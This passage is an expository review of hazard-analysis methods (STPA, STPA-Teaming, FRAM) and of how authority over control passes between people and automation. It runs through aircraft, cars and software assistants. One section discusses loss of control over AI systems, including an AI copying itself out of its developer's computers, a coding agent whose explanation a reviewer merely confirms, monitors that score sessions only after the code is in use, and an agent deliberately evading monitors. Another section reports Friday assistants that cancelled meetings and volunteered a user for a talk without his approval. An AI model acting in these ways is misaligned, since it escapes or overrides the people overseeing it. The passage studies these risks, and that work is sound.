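| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | Brake too long after touchdown | Adds water only after customers have lost their supply |
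| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | Release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | Keeps adding water when the tank is full |

The context in an unsafe control action has to describe the true situation, not what the controller believes. "The machine adds water while a person is draining a cracked tank" is an unsafe control action. The machine's lack of information about the drain is a possible cause, so it belongs in step 4. Analysts who put causes in the context tend to settle on one explanation before looking for others.

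Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds "provably complete". Any unsafe command must fall under one of them, since even braking too hard or too gently counts as a way of giving the action. But an analyst who considers all four can still miss some of the dangerous contexts under each.

### Why collaboration strains the method

An analyst can draw two controllers above one process in ordinary STPA, and Leveson and Thomas warn that each may then assume the other will act. The difficulty comes in step 3, where each statement describes only one controller and one action. The machine's job is to hold the tank's level, and a person should drain the tank if it is cracked, but it is dangerous if both happen at once. An analyst can include the other controller's action in the context, as in the tank's second row, but the standard procedure does not require checking every combination.

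Collaborating controllers may also exchange roles, join the group or lose contact while the system is running, but a single control structure diagram shows only one arrangement. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) addresses a related problem by extending STPA to systems that change their own behaviour in use.

Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, wanted to give analysts more guidance on collaboration. They use seven dimensions to describe how a group of controllers is set up:

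| Dimension | Possibilities | The tank |
|---|---|---|
| Types of controllers | Human–human, human–machine, machine–machine | Human–machine |
| Hierarchy | Supervisory, peer, or a mix | Peer: neither commands the other |
| Intent | Cooperative, mixed, adversarial | Cooperative |
| Connectivity | Global, local, disconnected | Disconnected |
| Information exchange | Active messages, passive observation, or prediction alone | Passive: each sees only the level |
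| Roles and responsibilities | Prescribed, dynamic, ad hoc | Prescribed: one valve each |
| Origins | Designed together, or meeting in the field | Designed together |

They also identify nine dynamics of collaborative control. Most of these examples come from outside their paper:

| Dynamic | Example |
|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Both pilots and the autopilot have 2,000 feet as the altitude for levelling off |
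| Lateral coordination | Collision avoidance systems on two aircraft agree that one will climb and the other descend |
| Mutually closing control loops | A spotter watches a load and directs a crane driver who cannot see it |
| Shared authority | A driver and a lane-keeping system both turn the steering wheel |
| Transfer of authority | One pilot says "I have control" and the other lets go |
| Dynamic authority | A tank controller may cut off customers, but only during an emergency |
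| Dynamic hierarchy | A wingman takes over as leader of a formation |
| Dynamic membership | A fresh drone joins a search when another leaves to recharge |
| Dynamic connectivity | A drone flies behind a hill and loses its radio link |

A handover is a transfer of authority. Most other changes in autonomy are cases of dynamic authority, because a machine can gain or lose a permission without anyone else taking over its work.

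### Unsafe combinations of control actions

In the extended method, STPA-Teaming, the analyst searches for unsafe *combinations* of control actions. If two controllers can each give or withhold actions A and B, each controller has four options (neither, A only, B only or both), so together they have 16 combinations. The analyst looks for contexts in which each combination would be hazardous.

Timing adds more cases. For two controllers and two actions, Kopeikin and colleagues list eight orderings of starts and ends, such as one controller starting A before the other ends B. A worker might flush sediment from the tank by draining 3 litres a second while the machine adds water at the same rate and customers draw none. If the worker closes the drain first, the level rises by 9 cm a minute until the machine stops. If the machine stops first, the level falls by 9 cm a minute.

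The number of combinations grows quickly. Three controllers with four actions each can give or withhold those actions in 2¹², or 4,096, ways. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that the MIT researchers used abstraction to make such lists manageable. They grouped combinations, discarded the groups that did not matter and examined the rest in more detail. Part of this work can be automated.

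The saving is easiest to see if the analyst starts by ignoring who does what and considers only which actions the team takes as a whole:

| What the team does | Detailed combinations included |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives A or B | 1 |
| Somebody gives A, nobody gives B | 3 |
| Somebody gives B, nobody gives A | 3 |
| Somebody gives A and somebody gives B | 9 |

If the team can never cause harm without action B, the analyst can discard four of the 16 combinations after considering two cases. With three controllers and four actions, the analyst has 16 cases to consider at the team level instead of 4,096 combinations.

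Grouping can also hide a hazard. "Somebody gives A" covers both one controller cutting the customers' supply by 2 litres a second and two controllers each cutting it by 2. Before discarding a group, the analyst therefore has to check whether it matters which controllers act and how many.

### Draining a cracked tank

The machine on the tank has one action, adding water, and the person has one, draining it. That makes four combinations:

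| Machine adds water | Person drains | Hazardous when |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Customers are drawing and the level is near its minimum |
| No | Yes | The level is already low |
| Yes | No | The tank is nearly full and more water is entering than leaving |
| Yes | Yes | The level must fall quickly, for example because the wall has cracked |

Suppose a worker sees a hairline crack in the wall, 1.2 m above the floor, and opens the drain. If the inflow stayed at 5 litres a second, the level would fall by 9 cm a minute and drop a metre in about 11 minutes. But the machine detects a dip of a few millimetres and raises the inflow to 8 litres a second. Customers and the drain together remove the same amount, so the level stays at 2.0 m and the water keeps pressing on the crack.

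Mismatched models are one explanation. The machine's model does not include a drain, so the machine responds to the open drain as it would to a rise in demand. The worker does not know that the inflow has increased, so when the level stays steady, the worker may decide that the drain is blocked and waste time trying to clear it. Similarly, the autopilot at Nagoya treated its pilot's push on the controls as a disturbance.

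Unclear authority could produce the same combination even if the machine had a sensor on the drain. The worker may assume that opening the drain overrides the 2.0 m target, while the engineer who programmed the controller assumed that only the control room could suspend it. Each would then expect the other's action to be overridden.

These explanations call for different repairs. A sensor on the drain and a display of the inflow would correct the models, but they would not settle whose goal takes priority. A switch beside the drain that closes the inlet would give the worker priority. With the inlet closed, the level would fall by 24 cm a minute, or a metre in just over four minutes. The analyst then has to check the repair for new hazards. If the worker closes the drain but forgets to release the switch, customers will continue to empty the tank with no water coming in.

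In STPA-Teaming, the analyst first looks for causes inside each controller, then goes through the nine dynamics, and then considers other causes, such as a stuck valve. This order makes it harder to blame "poor teamwork" for a fault in one controller's logic.

### What the comparisons can show

Kopeikin and colleagues used their framework to classify 101 interactions between controllers in aerospace systems, including drone light shows, flight formations and ground stations that assist a single airline pilot. They found each of the nine dynamics in some of the designs. On average, interactions in systems not yet in service had more of these dynamics than interactions in systems already in use.

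The MIT team warned that its sample of systems was not representative. Neogi and colleagues add that the team came across most of the systems while reading about teamwork, a literature that probably favours elaborate collaboration. The classification supports the claim that designers want these dynamics, but it does not measure how often the dynamics lead to accidents.

A stronger test of STPA-Teaming is whether it finds anything that an earlier analysis missed. Kopeikin (2024), in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, applied it to crewed and uncrewed aircraft sharing a mission and found causal factors that were not in the results of an earlier hazard analysis of the same system. Bishop (2024), in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, used both STPA and STPA-Teaming on a design in which aircraft must keep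 lasers pointed at each other. She found that poor coordination, as well as failed components, could break the link.

Kopeikin's result is encouraging, but he had developed the method himself and was examining a system that others had already studied. A second analyst with more time might have found new factors using ordinary STPA. A fairer trial would give independent teams the same documents and time. Judges who did not know which method each team had used would then compare the results.

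Leveson and Thomas claim more broadly that, in all the many comparisons with older methods, standard STPA found every causal scenario the other methods found and many more. Even if every comparison were fair, STPA's longer list may still be incomplete, because nobody knows how many scenarios every method missed. Whether the longer list leads to fewer accidents depends on how likely the extra scenarios are and whether engineers act on them.

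Experience in aviation gives reason to doubt that any list will be complete. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of the incidents, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. Aviation authorities are nevertheless interested in STPA, and the FAA has reported on a joint effort with other authorities and NASA to evaluate it for uses that include aircraft development and certification.

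### Coordination, resonance and interdependence

STPA-Coordination, an older extension, focuses on how interdependent decision-makers coordinate. For the cracked tank, an analyst using it would examine what the worker and the machine need to communicate before either changes the flow. STPA-Teaming covers such coordination as "lateral coordination", but the analyst starts with combinations of actions.

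STPA-Coordination therefore seems better suited to systems where engineers already know who depends on whom. STPA-Teaming should be better at finding controllers that nobody expected to interfere with each other, though it would also produce a longer list to check. Recent papers that use STPA-Coordination include *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) and *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026), the latter from Norway's defence research establishment.

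Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, starts from everyday work instead of unsafe commands. The analyst describes each function by six aspects: its input, its output, the preconditions for starting it, its resources, what controls it and its time limits. The output of one function may be the input, resource or control of another, so variation in one can spread to others. Small variations that are harmless on their own can combine into a large effect, which Hollnagel compares to resonance. An analyst who looked only for failures or wrong commands could miss this effect.

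Interdependence analysis grew out of the proposal by Johnson, Bradshaw and their colleagues to design for what people and machines need from each other. For each task, the analyst records which partners can do it alone, which need help and which could provide it. The analyst then works out what the partners must be able to observe, predict and direct.

Safety researchers have paired FRAM with interdependence analysis for workplaces where people work beside collaborative robots. Suppose a robot holds a heavy panel while a worker screws it in place, and the robot lets go after 40 seconds. An analyst using FRAM would notice that the worker sometimes needs 45 seconds and that the robot does not adjust its timing to match. Using interdependence analysis, the analyst would also see that the worker cannot hold the panel alone, and so needs to know when the robot will let go and be able to delay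 the release.

Using the two methods together is useful because a map of variation does not specify what information the worker needs, and a table of who depends on whom can miss variation in timing. But many collaborative robots still repeat fairly fixed movements from set positions, so their workplaces are a limited test of methods for teams whose roles and authority change during the work.

### Electric aircraft

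NASA sponsored the work on STPA-Teaming as part of a programme on electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. All current proposals for these aircraft put a computer between the pilot's controls and the flight surfaces or rotors. The aircraft can be hard to control when they switch from winged flight to hovering, so designers have proposed an automatic hover mode. One version would engage by itself below a certain speed, which would transfer authority without the pilot ordering it, at low altitude over a city.

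Neogi and colleagues point out that existing certification rules assume that an aircraft is a tool of its pilots. Safety assessments also rely on long experience of how crews respond to failures, and designers have no such experience with new divisions of work.

The programme also produced STPA+, a method developed at Iowa State University to complement automated verification. It is meant to catch dangerous scenarios that are missing from the model being verified because engineers defined the safety constraints incorrectly, put too few limits on the process models or designed the controllers inadequately.

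When an analysis finds an unsafe combination, an obvious remedy is to have one partner monitor the other. Researchers at Penn State tested several forms of monitoring in a simulated drone delivery service with five electric vehicles and 60 flights. One vehicle's degraded battery could leave it without enough energy to complete a flight. No form of monitoring detected the problem perfectly. Accuracy depended on which partner had the information and when it checked. Monitoring also added to everyone's workload, and when workload rose, partners sometimes delayed a check until it was too late to help. A requirement that "the operator shall monitor the battery" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies when to check, what information to use and which other work to put off.

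### AI systems as controllers

Researchers have begun to use the same methods to study loss of control over AI systems, which ranges from an AI copying itself out of its developer's computers to a slow decline in human influence. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) proposes STAMP as a common framework for identifying its causes.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses an AI coding agent working inside a generic AI company. In its STPA control structure, the controlled process is the company's codebase, and the three controllers are a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself. One hazard is that the safeguards no longer match the model's abilities or level of autonomy.

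One unsafe control action is the safety team stopping the agent too late, after it has produced harmful outputs. Even if nothing breaks, the team may recognise the danger but have to wait for the company's decision procedure, or a warning may get stuck in a queue.

Carlucci and colleagues also used FRAM, and the human reviewer was a central concern. The reviewer receives the agent's code and the agent's explanation of it, and may confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. The person's model and the machine's may then agree only because one has shaped the other. The public accounts that Carlucci and colleagues drew on also describe automated monitoring that examines a session only after it ends, so the code may already be in use when the risk score arrives. An analyst using STPA-Teaming could list this as an unsafe ordering in which the reviewer approves the change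 before the monitor finishes.

Replacing the model can suddenly change the agent's behaviour while the monitors are still calibrated for the old model. Other safeguards may weaken gradually, as staff add exceptions to permissions and remove alerts that have never caught anything. Productivity pressure and alert fatigue drive many of these changes, so safeguards that seem independent can weaken together.

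The analysis is based on public documents, so it describes how companies say they work and not what their staff do each day. Carlucci and colleagues expect other analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards. They also used a language model to suggest loss scenarios, which may have influenced what they considered. FRAM is also limited here because it assumes that everyone is trying to do the work properly, which would not be true of an agent that deliberately evaded its monitors.

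Carlucci and colleagues used System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, a related method for early designs, to check whether the published rules for controlling these systems were complete. They found a named controller with authority to expand an AI system's deployment, but none with authority to reduce it. A company may have assigned that authority internally, but outsiders cannot check this from the public record.

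## What triggers a change of autonomy, and who may order it

A system whose autonomy can change during use needs a trigger for the change and somebody or something with authority to order it. In adaptable automation, a person changes the machine's level of autonomy, while in adaptive automation the machine changes it by rules its designers set in advance. Even a perfect trigger has no effect if nobody has authority to act on it, and Carlucci and colleagues found this gap in the published rules for scaling back AI deployments.

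### From fixed to adaptive allocation

Adaptive automation grew out of a US Air Force project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit, which began at the University of Illinois in 1974. William Rouse and his colleagues found situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. Lists of what people and machines do better were little help, because often either could do the task acceptably. According to Inagaki, Rouse then asked why a task should belong to only the person or only the machine. In 1977 he proposed moving tasks between operator and machine from moment to moment, to keep the operator's workload near an optimum.

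The US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force developed the idea in the Pilot's Associate, a set of cooperating programs that assessed the aircraft and its surroundings, revised the mission plan when a threat appeared and chose what to show the pilot. The programme exposed many gaps in the technology. Rouse concluded that designers of an adaptive aid need to thoroughly understand everything else that goes on in the cockpit.

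Some changes of control during use are not adaptive. For example, strong winds may force a crew to switch to a runway that has no equipment for automatic landing. The pilots would then have to disconnect the autopilot and fly the approach by hand, over mountains and with little time. Control would pass from machine to people without any rule-based check of whether the change helps safety or workload, and in this case it would harm both.

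### Three kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Input | Rule | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical event | A detected event, such as an approaching missile | If the event occurs, the machine takes over the function | The event says little about how busy this particular operator is |
| Measurement | Heart rate, pupil size, steering activity or errors | If workload passes a threshold, the machine takes a task; if it drops, the machine returns it | The change comes late, or control switches back and forth |
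| Predictive model | The operator's recent actions and the tasks waiting | If the model forecasts an overload, the machine takes a task beforehand | The model does not fit this operator |

Triggers based on critical events are the easiest to build, since the machine only has to detect the event. How much control the person has over what follows can vary. In one mode of the US Navy's Aegis combat system, the machine prepares a weapon and the operator presses the fire button. In another, the ship defends itself without the operator, because an attack may leave too little time for a person to act. Reaching a place can also serve as the event. De Winter and colleagues mention automated cars that change mode according to where they are on the map.

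Unlike triggers based on events, triggers based on measurements of the operator adapt to the individual, which matters because two people in the same emergency may have very different amounts of attention to spare. But a fall in performance becomes measurable only after the person has begun to struggle, and sensors react to small, meaningless fluctuations. Some operators also dislike constant monitoring. The machine may also shift control towards the person. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, describes a lane-keeping system that detects when a driver has hardly steered for a while and returns the steering to restore the driver's attention. If the driver is inactive because of drowsiness, this trigger returns control to someone who is less able to drive safely.

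Using the same workload threshold to take a task from the operator and to return it can cause rapid switching, or short cycling. Suppose a machine takes over a tracking task when the operator's workload passes 70 on some scale and returns it when workload falls below 70. If the operator's other work amounts to 62 and tracking adds 15, the machine takes the task at 77, returns it when workload drops to 62, and the cycle repeats. Setting the return threshold at 50 stops the cycle, because adding 15 to anything below 50 cannot reach 70. The gap between the two thresholds has to be larger than the workload the task adds.

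Laboratory results conflict on whether switching control between person and machine at short intervals harms performance. In 1995, Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched a tracking task between the two every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. A 1994 flight-management study by Glenn and colleagues found no such harm, and reactions on one task were faster.

A predictive model is meant to trigger a change of autonomy before performance drops. In 1978 Walden and Rouse treated the pilot as a single server with a queue of customers, where each customer is an event that needs attention and flying the aircraft can interrupt the rest. Prediction is useful because a small increase in events can make the waits much longer. In the simplest queueing model, if a pilot needs an average of 12 seconds per event and gets four events a minute, each event waits an average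 of 48 seconds. At four and a half events a minute, the average wait is 108 seconds. A machine that predicts the extra events can take some of them while the pilot still appears to be coping.

Other models compare the operator's actions with known plans to infer what they are trying to do, or estimate which tasks compete for the same mental resources. Kaber and Riley instead used an early sign, a decline in performance on a secondary task, to trigger help with the main one.

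### The dispute over authority

A computer could carry out such a rule without asking anyone. Charles Billings and David Woods opposed this. Human-centred automation gives the person final authority, and they held that this must include deciding when the machine's role changes, because the person is ultimately responsible for safety. A practical objection is that computers fail, and a person who cannot trust the machine to choose the right moment has to watch it constantly, which adds to the work that automation was supposed to reduce.

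The law often supports the same position. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. In the United States, the pilot in command is legally responsible for the flight however much of it is automated. In a talk covered in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, the engineer Amy Pritchett said that a person can delegate authority to a machine and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. If the machine is also allowed to take authority for itself, the person can be responsible for an action they neither ordered nor could have stopped.

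Rouse objected that people need help most when they have the least attention to spare for managing it. A pilot with enough time to instruct and supervise an aid could probably do the task without one. He concluded that in some cases the aid has to start the change.

Two accidents show the danger of leaving every action to the crew. Near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 had extended the speed brakes, panels that help an aircraft descend, and then lost track of their position. When the ground-proximity alarm sounded, they immediately pulled up and applied maximum thrust but did not retract the speed brakes, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that the machine should have been allowed to retract them, because it is almost impossible to imagine a pilot wanting speed brakes and maximum thrust together. Over southern Germany in 2002, the collision avoidance systems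 on two aircraft coordinated their advice, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend. The systems had no authority to make either crew comply, and the aircraft collided after both crews descended.

As a compromise, Inagaki would let the machine act without an order in an emergency if the operator has already approved that kind of life-saving action. The operator still sets the policy but does not decide when the machine acts. This works for a pilot who has trained with the system and knows what he or she has approved, but it is less convincing for a driver whose new car came with the function switched on.

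### The rejected take-off

Inagaki wanted to settle the dispute by calculation. *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (Inagaki, 1995) had already used a probabilistic model to argue that control should not always stay with the person. His best-known case is an engine failure during take-off. The crew should stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed called V1 and otherwise continue, because from V1 onwards it may no longer be able to stop on the runway. They have one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to act.

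The model makes these assumptions:

- An alert may be correct (C) or false (F).
- The pilot may judge it correct ("c"), judge it false ("f") or hesitate ("h").
- A pilot who hesitates follows one of two policies. Under the trustful policy (TP), the pilot assumes that the engine has failed. Under the distrustful policy (DP), the pilot assumes that it is working.
- A wrong or late decision has a cost, Z. The aircraft may take off when it should have stopped, and then have to dump fuel and make an emergency landing. It may stop unnecessarily. Or it may brake too late and run off the end of the runway.

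The quantity to compare is the expected loss once an alert has sounded, L = E[Z | alert]. For a pilot, it is an average over the two possible states of the alert and the three possible judgements:

L = Σ P(a | alert) × P(j | a) × E[Z | a, j], where a is C or F, and j is "c", "f" or "h".

Inagaki compared this loss for a trustful pilot, a distrustful pilot and an automated system (AS):

| When the alert sounds | Order of expected losses | Who should decide |
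|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | L(DP) ≤ L(TP) ≤ L(AS) | The pilot |
| Near V1, when a pilot who does not hesitate can still begin to stop in time | L(DP) ≤ L(TP); L(AS) has no fixed place | Depends on the probabilities and costs |
| Almost at V1, when only the automation can begin to stop in time | L(DP) ≤ L(TP); L(AS) has no fixed place | Depends on the probabilities and costs |
| So close to V1 that neither can | L(AS) ≤ L(DP) ≤ L(TP) | The automation |

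Far below V1, a pilot has time to check an alert and may recognise a false one that an automated system would obey. At the last moment before V1, the right decision is to continue the takeoff whether or not the engine has failed, and the main danger is that the pilot will try to stop anyway. Inagaki concluded that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot.

The wording of the alert also matters. "Engine failure" means the pilot should stop before V1 but continue after it, so the pilot has to interpret the message at a critical moment. If the display shows "Go" or "Abort" instead, the three losses in the last row of the table become equal, and there is no longer a mathematical case for overriding the pilot in that situation. Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested this in a simulator of a two-engine aircraft in 1999. The clearer messages improved decisions, but some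 aircraft still overran the runway when the pilot had full authority, while none did when the computer could take over and continue the take-off.

The proof shows that neither party should always decide, but it does not determine the speed at which authority should pass. In the middle rows, the answer depends on how often alerts are false, how often pilots err and how bad each outcome is, all of which vary with the aircraft and the runway. The model also leaves out that transferring authority at a certain speed gives the crew one more mode change to keep track of, a burden that the accidents at Toulouse and Orly made plain.

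### Warn or act when the machine may be wrong

A machine that steps in because a person seems to be failing has to judge both the situation and the person, and it can be wrong about either. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, analyzed this problem in a car. In their first case, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind it does nothing. The computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes.

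Let U mean that the situation is unsafe and NA that the driver is taking no action, with quotation marks for the computer's judgement. If its two judgements fail independently, the chances of preventing the accident are:

- by warning: P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA) × P(driver acts | warning)
- by braking: P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA)

If the computer recognises 95% of unsafe situations and 99% of inactive drivers, and drivers respond to 60% of warnings in time, braking would prevent 94% of the accidents and warning would prevent 56%. Braking can never do worse on this measure, because a warning prevents an accident only if the driver also responds in time.

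The computer is equally likely to intervene by mistake in a safe situation whether it warns the driver or brakes, since this depends only on its judgement. But a false warning annoys the driver and erodes trust, while false emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision. Inagaki and Sheridan did not combine these harms with the benefits in one figure.

A simplified illustration can do so. Let *q* be the chance that the machine is right that the person is failing, *r* the chance that a warning succeeds in time, *W* the loss from a wrong intervention and *M* the loss from a missed one. Assume that a mistaken warning costs nothing and that a correct intervention always works. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*W*. Warning has an expected loss of *q*(1 − *r*)*M*. Acting is therefore better when

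(1 − *q*)*W* < *q*(1 − *r*)*M*.

| | *q* | *r* | *W* | *M* | Loss from acting | Loss from warning | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little time, serious harm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.8 | Act |
| Ample time, mild harm | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | Warn |

The machine is equally reliable in both rows. When time is short and the harm is serious, acting would be better even if the machine were right only slightly more than a third of the time. When time is ample and the harm is mild, the machine would have to be right more than 99% of the time for acting to be better.

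Designers can easily overestimate *q* by confusing it with the accuracy of the sensors. Suppose the computer makes a million checks, 100 of them during a real emergency with an inactive driver. It detects 99 of these but also raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 safe checks, or about 1,000 times. Only 9% of its alarms are correct. With the values in the table's first row, the loss from acting is about 0.91 and the loss from warning is 0.18, so the computer should only warn.

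Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms. If a slightly later judgement cuts them to one in 100,000, about 91% of alarms will be correct. But the driver then has less time to respond to a warning, a disadvantage Inagaki and Sheridan noted, so *r* falls as *q* rises. Both changes favour a machine that warns early and acts only at the last moment.

A wrong intervention sometimes does as much harm as a missed one. On Boeing's 737 MAX, an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

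### Hard and soft protection

In Inagaki and Sheridan's second case, a driver is about to do something dangerous, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is approaching from behind. The computer may infer the intention early, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror. If it acts, it has to prevent something the driver wants to do, rather than do something the driver has neglected.

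Under hard protection, the car ignores the driver's steering input for a while, so the driver cannot override it. Under soft protection, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but a driver who pushes harder can still change lanes. Hard protection prevents more accidents because soft protection works only if the driver yields to the resistance. But if the computer is wrong about the approaching car, hard protection blocks a safe manoeuvre, while soft protection only makes it harder.

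An unnecessary stiffening of the wheel may not bother a driver, because someone who is not steering will not feel it. This advantage would be lost if the car announced each intervention, which would be as annoying as false warnings. But without announcements, the driver has no chance to learn what the car can do or when its assessment of traffic is wrong.

Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai tested these designs on drivers in a simulator whose computer never made a mistake. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change, even though it prevented more collisions than a warning did. People may be unwilling to let a machine block an action they have chosen, even if they are willing to let it act when they have failed to. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*,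 reports that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection although it may not always prevent the error.

Real machines make mistakes, which makes acceptance even harder. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) studied automation that took safety actions without allowing people to intervene. Trust persisted when the automation was completely reliable but tended to fall when it was highly but not perfectly reliable. Trust also fell when people disagreed with the automation and the automation was right. A correct intervention can therefore reduce an operator's trust if the operator does not see the reason for it.

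### Automatic braking and ground-collision avoidance

Japan's Institute for Traffic Accident Research and Data Analysis examined 359 head-on and rear-end collisions from 1993 to 2001 for which it had detailed records. In 37.9% of them, the driver neither braked nor steered, so a system that only helps a driver brake harder would have done nothing. The data cover only collisions, so they leave out drivers who reacted in time to avoid one.

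Japanese regulators nevertheless allowed automatic emergency braking at first only to reduce the damage from a collision, not to avoid it, because they feared drivers would stop paying attention. Inagaki answered by distinguishing overtrust, a mistaken belief that a system is trustworthy, from overreliance, a mistaken decision to depend on it. Drivers who rely on adaptive cruise control get a rest on every journey, but emergency braking works for only a few seconds, and drivers gain nothing by doing something else in that time. If it failed, they would have no time to correct it. Even a driver who overtrusted the system would therefore have little reason to rely on it.

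The argument assumes that drivers weigh the benefits moment by moment, but a driver who feels generally safer might still look at a phone more often. In 2011 a Japanese government task force accepted Inagaki's reasoning and decided that the systems should avoid collisions, braking as late as possible to avoid interfering with the driver's own actions.

Later crash records support the change. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with only a collision warning ran into the car ahead 27% less often than cars without one, and that cars with both a warning and automatic braking did so 50% less often. People who buy safety equipment may drive differently from other people, but we would expect a gap between the two figures if many drivers do not respond to warnings in time.

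A simulation by Inagaki and Furukawa supports the same conclusion. They modelled drivers whose vigilance declined during long, uneventful use of adaptive cruise control, and then had the car ahead brake sharply. Significantly more accidents occurred when the system only gave an alert than when it braked after the driver failed to respond, or braked and gave the alert at the same time. Inagaki places braking with a simultaneous alert at automation level 6.5, between giving the human a limited time to veto an action and reporting the action afterwards.

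Combat aircraft use a similar design. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground, the automatic ground collision avoidance system warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot does so firmly, the system does not intervene. Otherwise it takes control, flies the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16 fighters in 2014 and has credited it with saving more than ten pilots. Automatic action suits this situation unusually well because the pilot may be unconscious and unable to respond to a warning, and inaction would destroy the aircraft and kill the pilot.

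### Waiting for a person who may not answer

Besides warning the person or acting, a system can ask the person and take the decision back if no answer comes. Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe studied this in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), after trying out software assistants on themselves and their colleagues at the University of Southern California. Each assistant, called Friday, could reschedule its user's meetings and volunteer the user to give talks. An early version learned from its user when to act alone and when to ask. If it asked and got no reply within a time limit, it acted.

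Some of the results were embarrassing. One assistant cancelled a meeting with its user's division director because it had overgeneralised from its training examples. Another ran out of time waiting for an answer and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because it followed its learned rule correctly but took no account of the annoyance to everyone else. A fourth volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give.

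The researchers replaced the fixed rule with transfer-of-control strategies. A strategy is a planned sequence of transfers, such as "ask the user, then ask a colleague, then decide alone". It can also include actions that buy time, such as postponing a meeting. If one person holds the decision, its expected value is

EU = ∫ *p*(*t*) [*Q*(*t*) − *C*(*t*)] d*t*,

where *p*(*t*) is the probability density of an answer at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the expected quality of the decision and *C*(*t*) is the cost of having waited that long. The assistant compares different sequences and picks the one with the highest expected value.

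Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and the assistant's 6, and the user has a steady 20% chance per minute of answering. The expected gain from waiting is then 0.2 × (10 − 6), or 0.8 a minute. If the harm from each extra minute starts at zero and rises by 0.1 every minute as people gather in the meeting room, the assistant should wait eight minutes and then decide. By then, there is about an 80% chance that the user has answered. Postponing the meeting would reduce the harm from waiting and justify a longer wait, but each postponement does some harm of its own, which the assistant with the 50 postponements had ignored.

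This method improves on a fixed time limit because the machine plans, before it asks, what to do if no one replies. The difficulty is that someone has to estimate how good each decision would be, and an assistant that overrates its own judgement will stop waiting too soon.

### Which works better in experiments

Early experiments supported both sides of the dispute over authority. In 1991, Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that people managed resources more efficiently when they could decide whether to automate a separate tracking task. In 1993, Hilburn and colleagues found a slight disadvantage when the computer made the change. But Harris and colleagues found in 1994 that leaving the change to people could be less effective when workload rose abruptly or unexpectedly. They had also found that tired people were less likely to switch the automation on, even when they were supposed to use it,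 which fits Rouse's objection.

A later review, *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023), found similarly mixed results across 14 studies, mostly of driving and aerospace. Performance tended to be better when the machine set the level of automation, but situation awareness and trust tended to be higher when the person set it. The studies disagreed about workload. One found that people felt less workload when they controlled the level, while another, which also measured workload objectively, found that workload was lower when the machine controlled it.

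People who could set the level of autonomy mostly chose low levels and changed them as little as possible, so they rarely saw what the automation could do and did not develop a full mental model of it. Giving people authority over the level does not ensure that they will learn to use it.

The review described patterns across the studies without pooling their results statistically. Saghafian and colleagues also found that researchers use the terms inconsistently, so studies of "adaptive automation" may not be testing the same thing. One of the 14 studies concluded that neither approach could maximise performance while maintaining situation awareness.

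In *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (2022), Gloria Calhoun of the US Air Force Research Laboratory argues that designers should let the operator control the level of automation. Her case is strongest when operators have time to choose and know things the machine cannot sense, and weakest in the seconds before a crash, when nobody would have time to choose.

The best level can also depend on what a designer wants to improve. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated one step of a nuclear emergency procedure, shutting off the coolant flow in a pipe. Operators finished soonest when the machine gave them a limited time to veto its action, but their workload was lowest when it acted and informed them afterwards.

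### A different level for each stage of a decision

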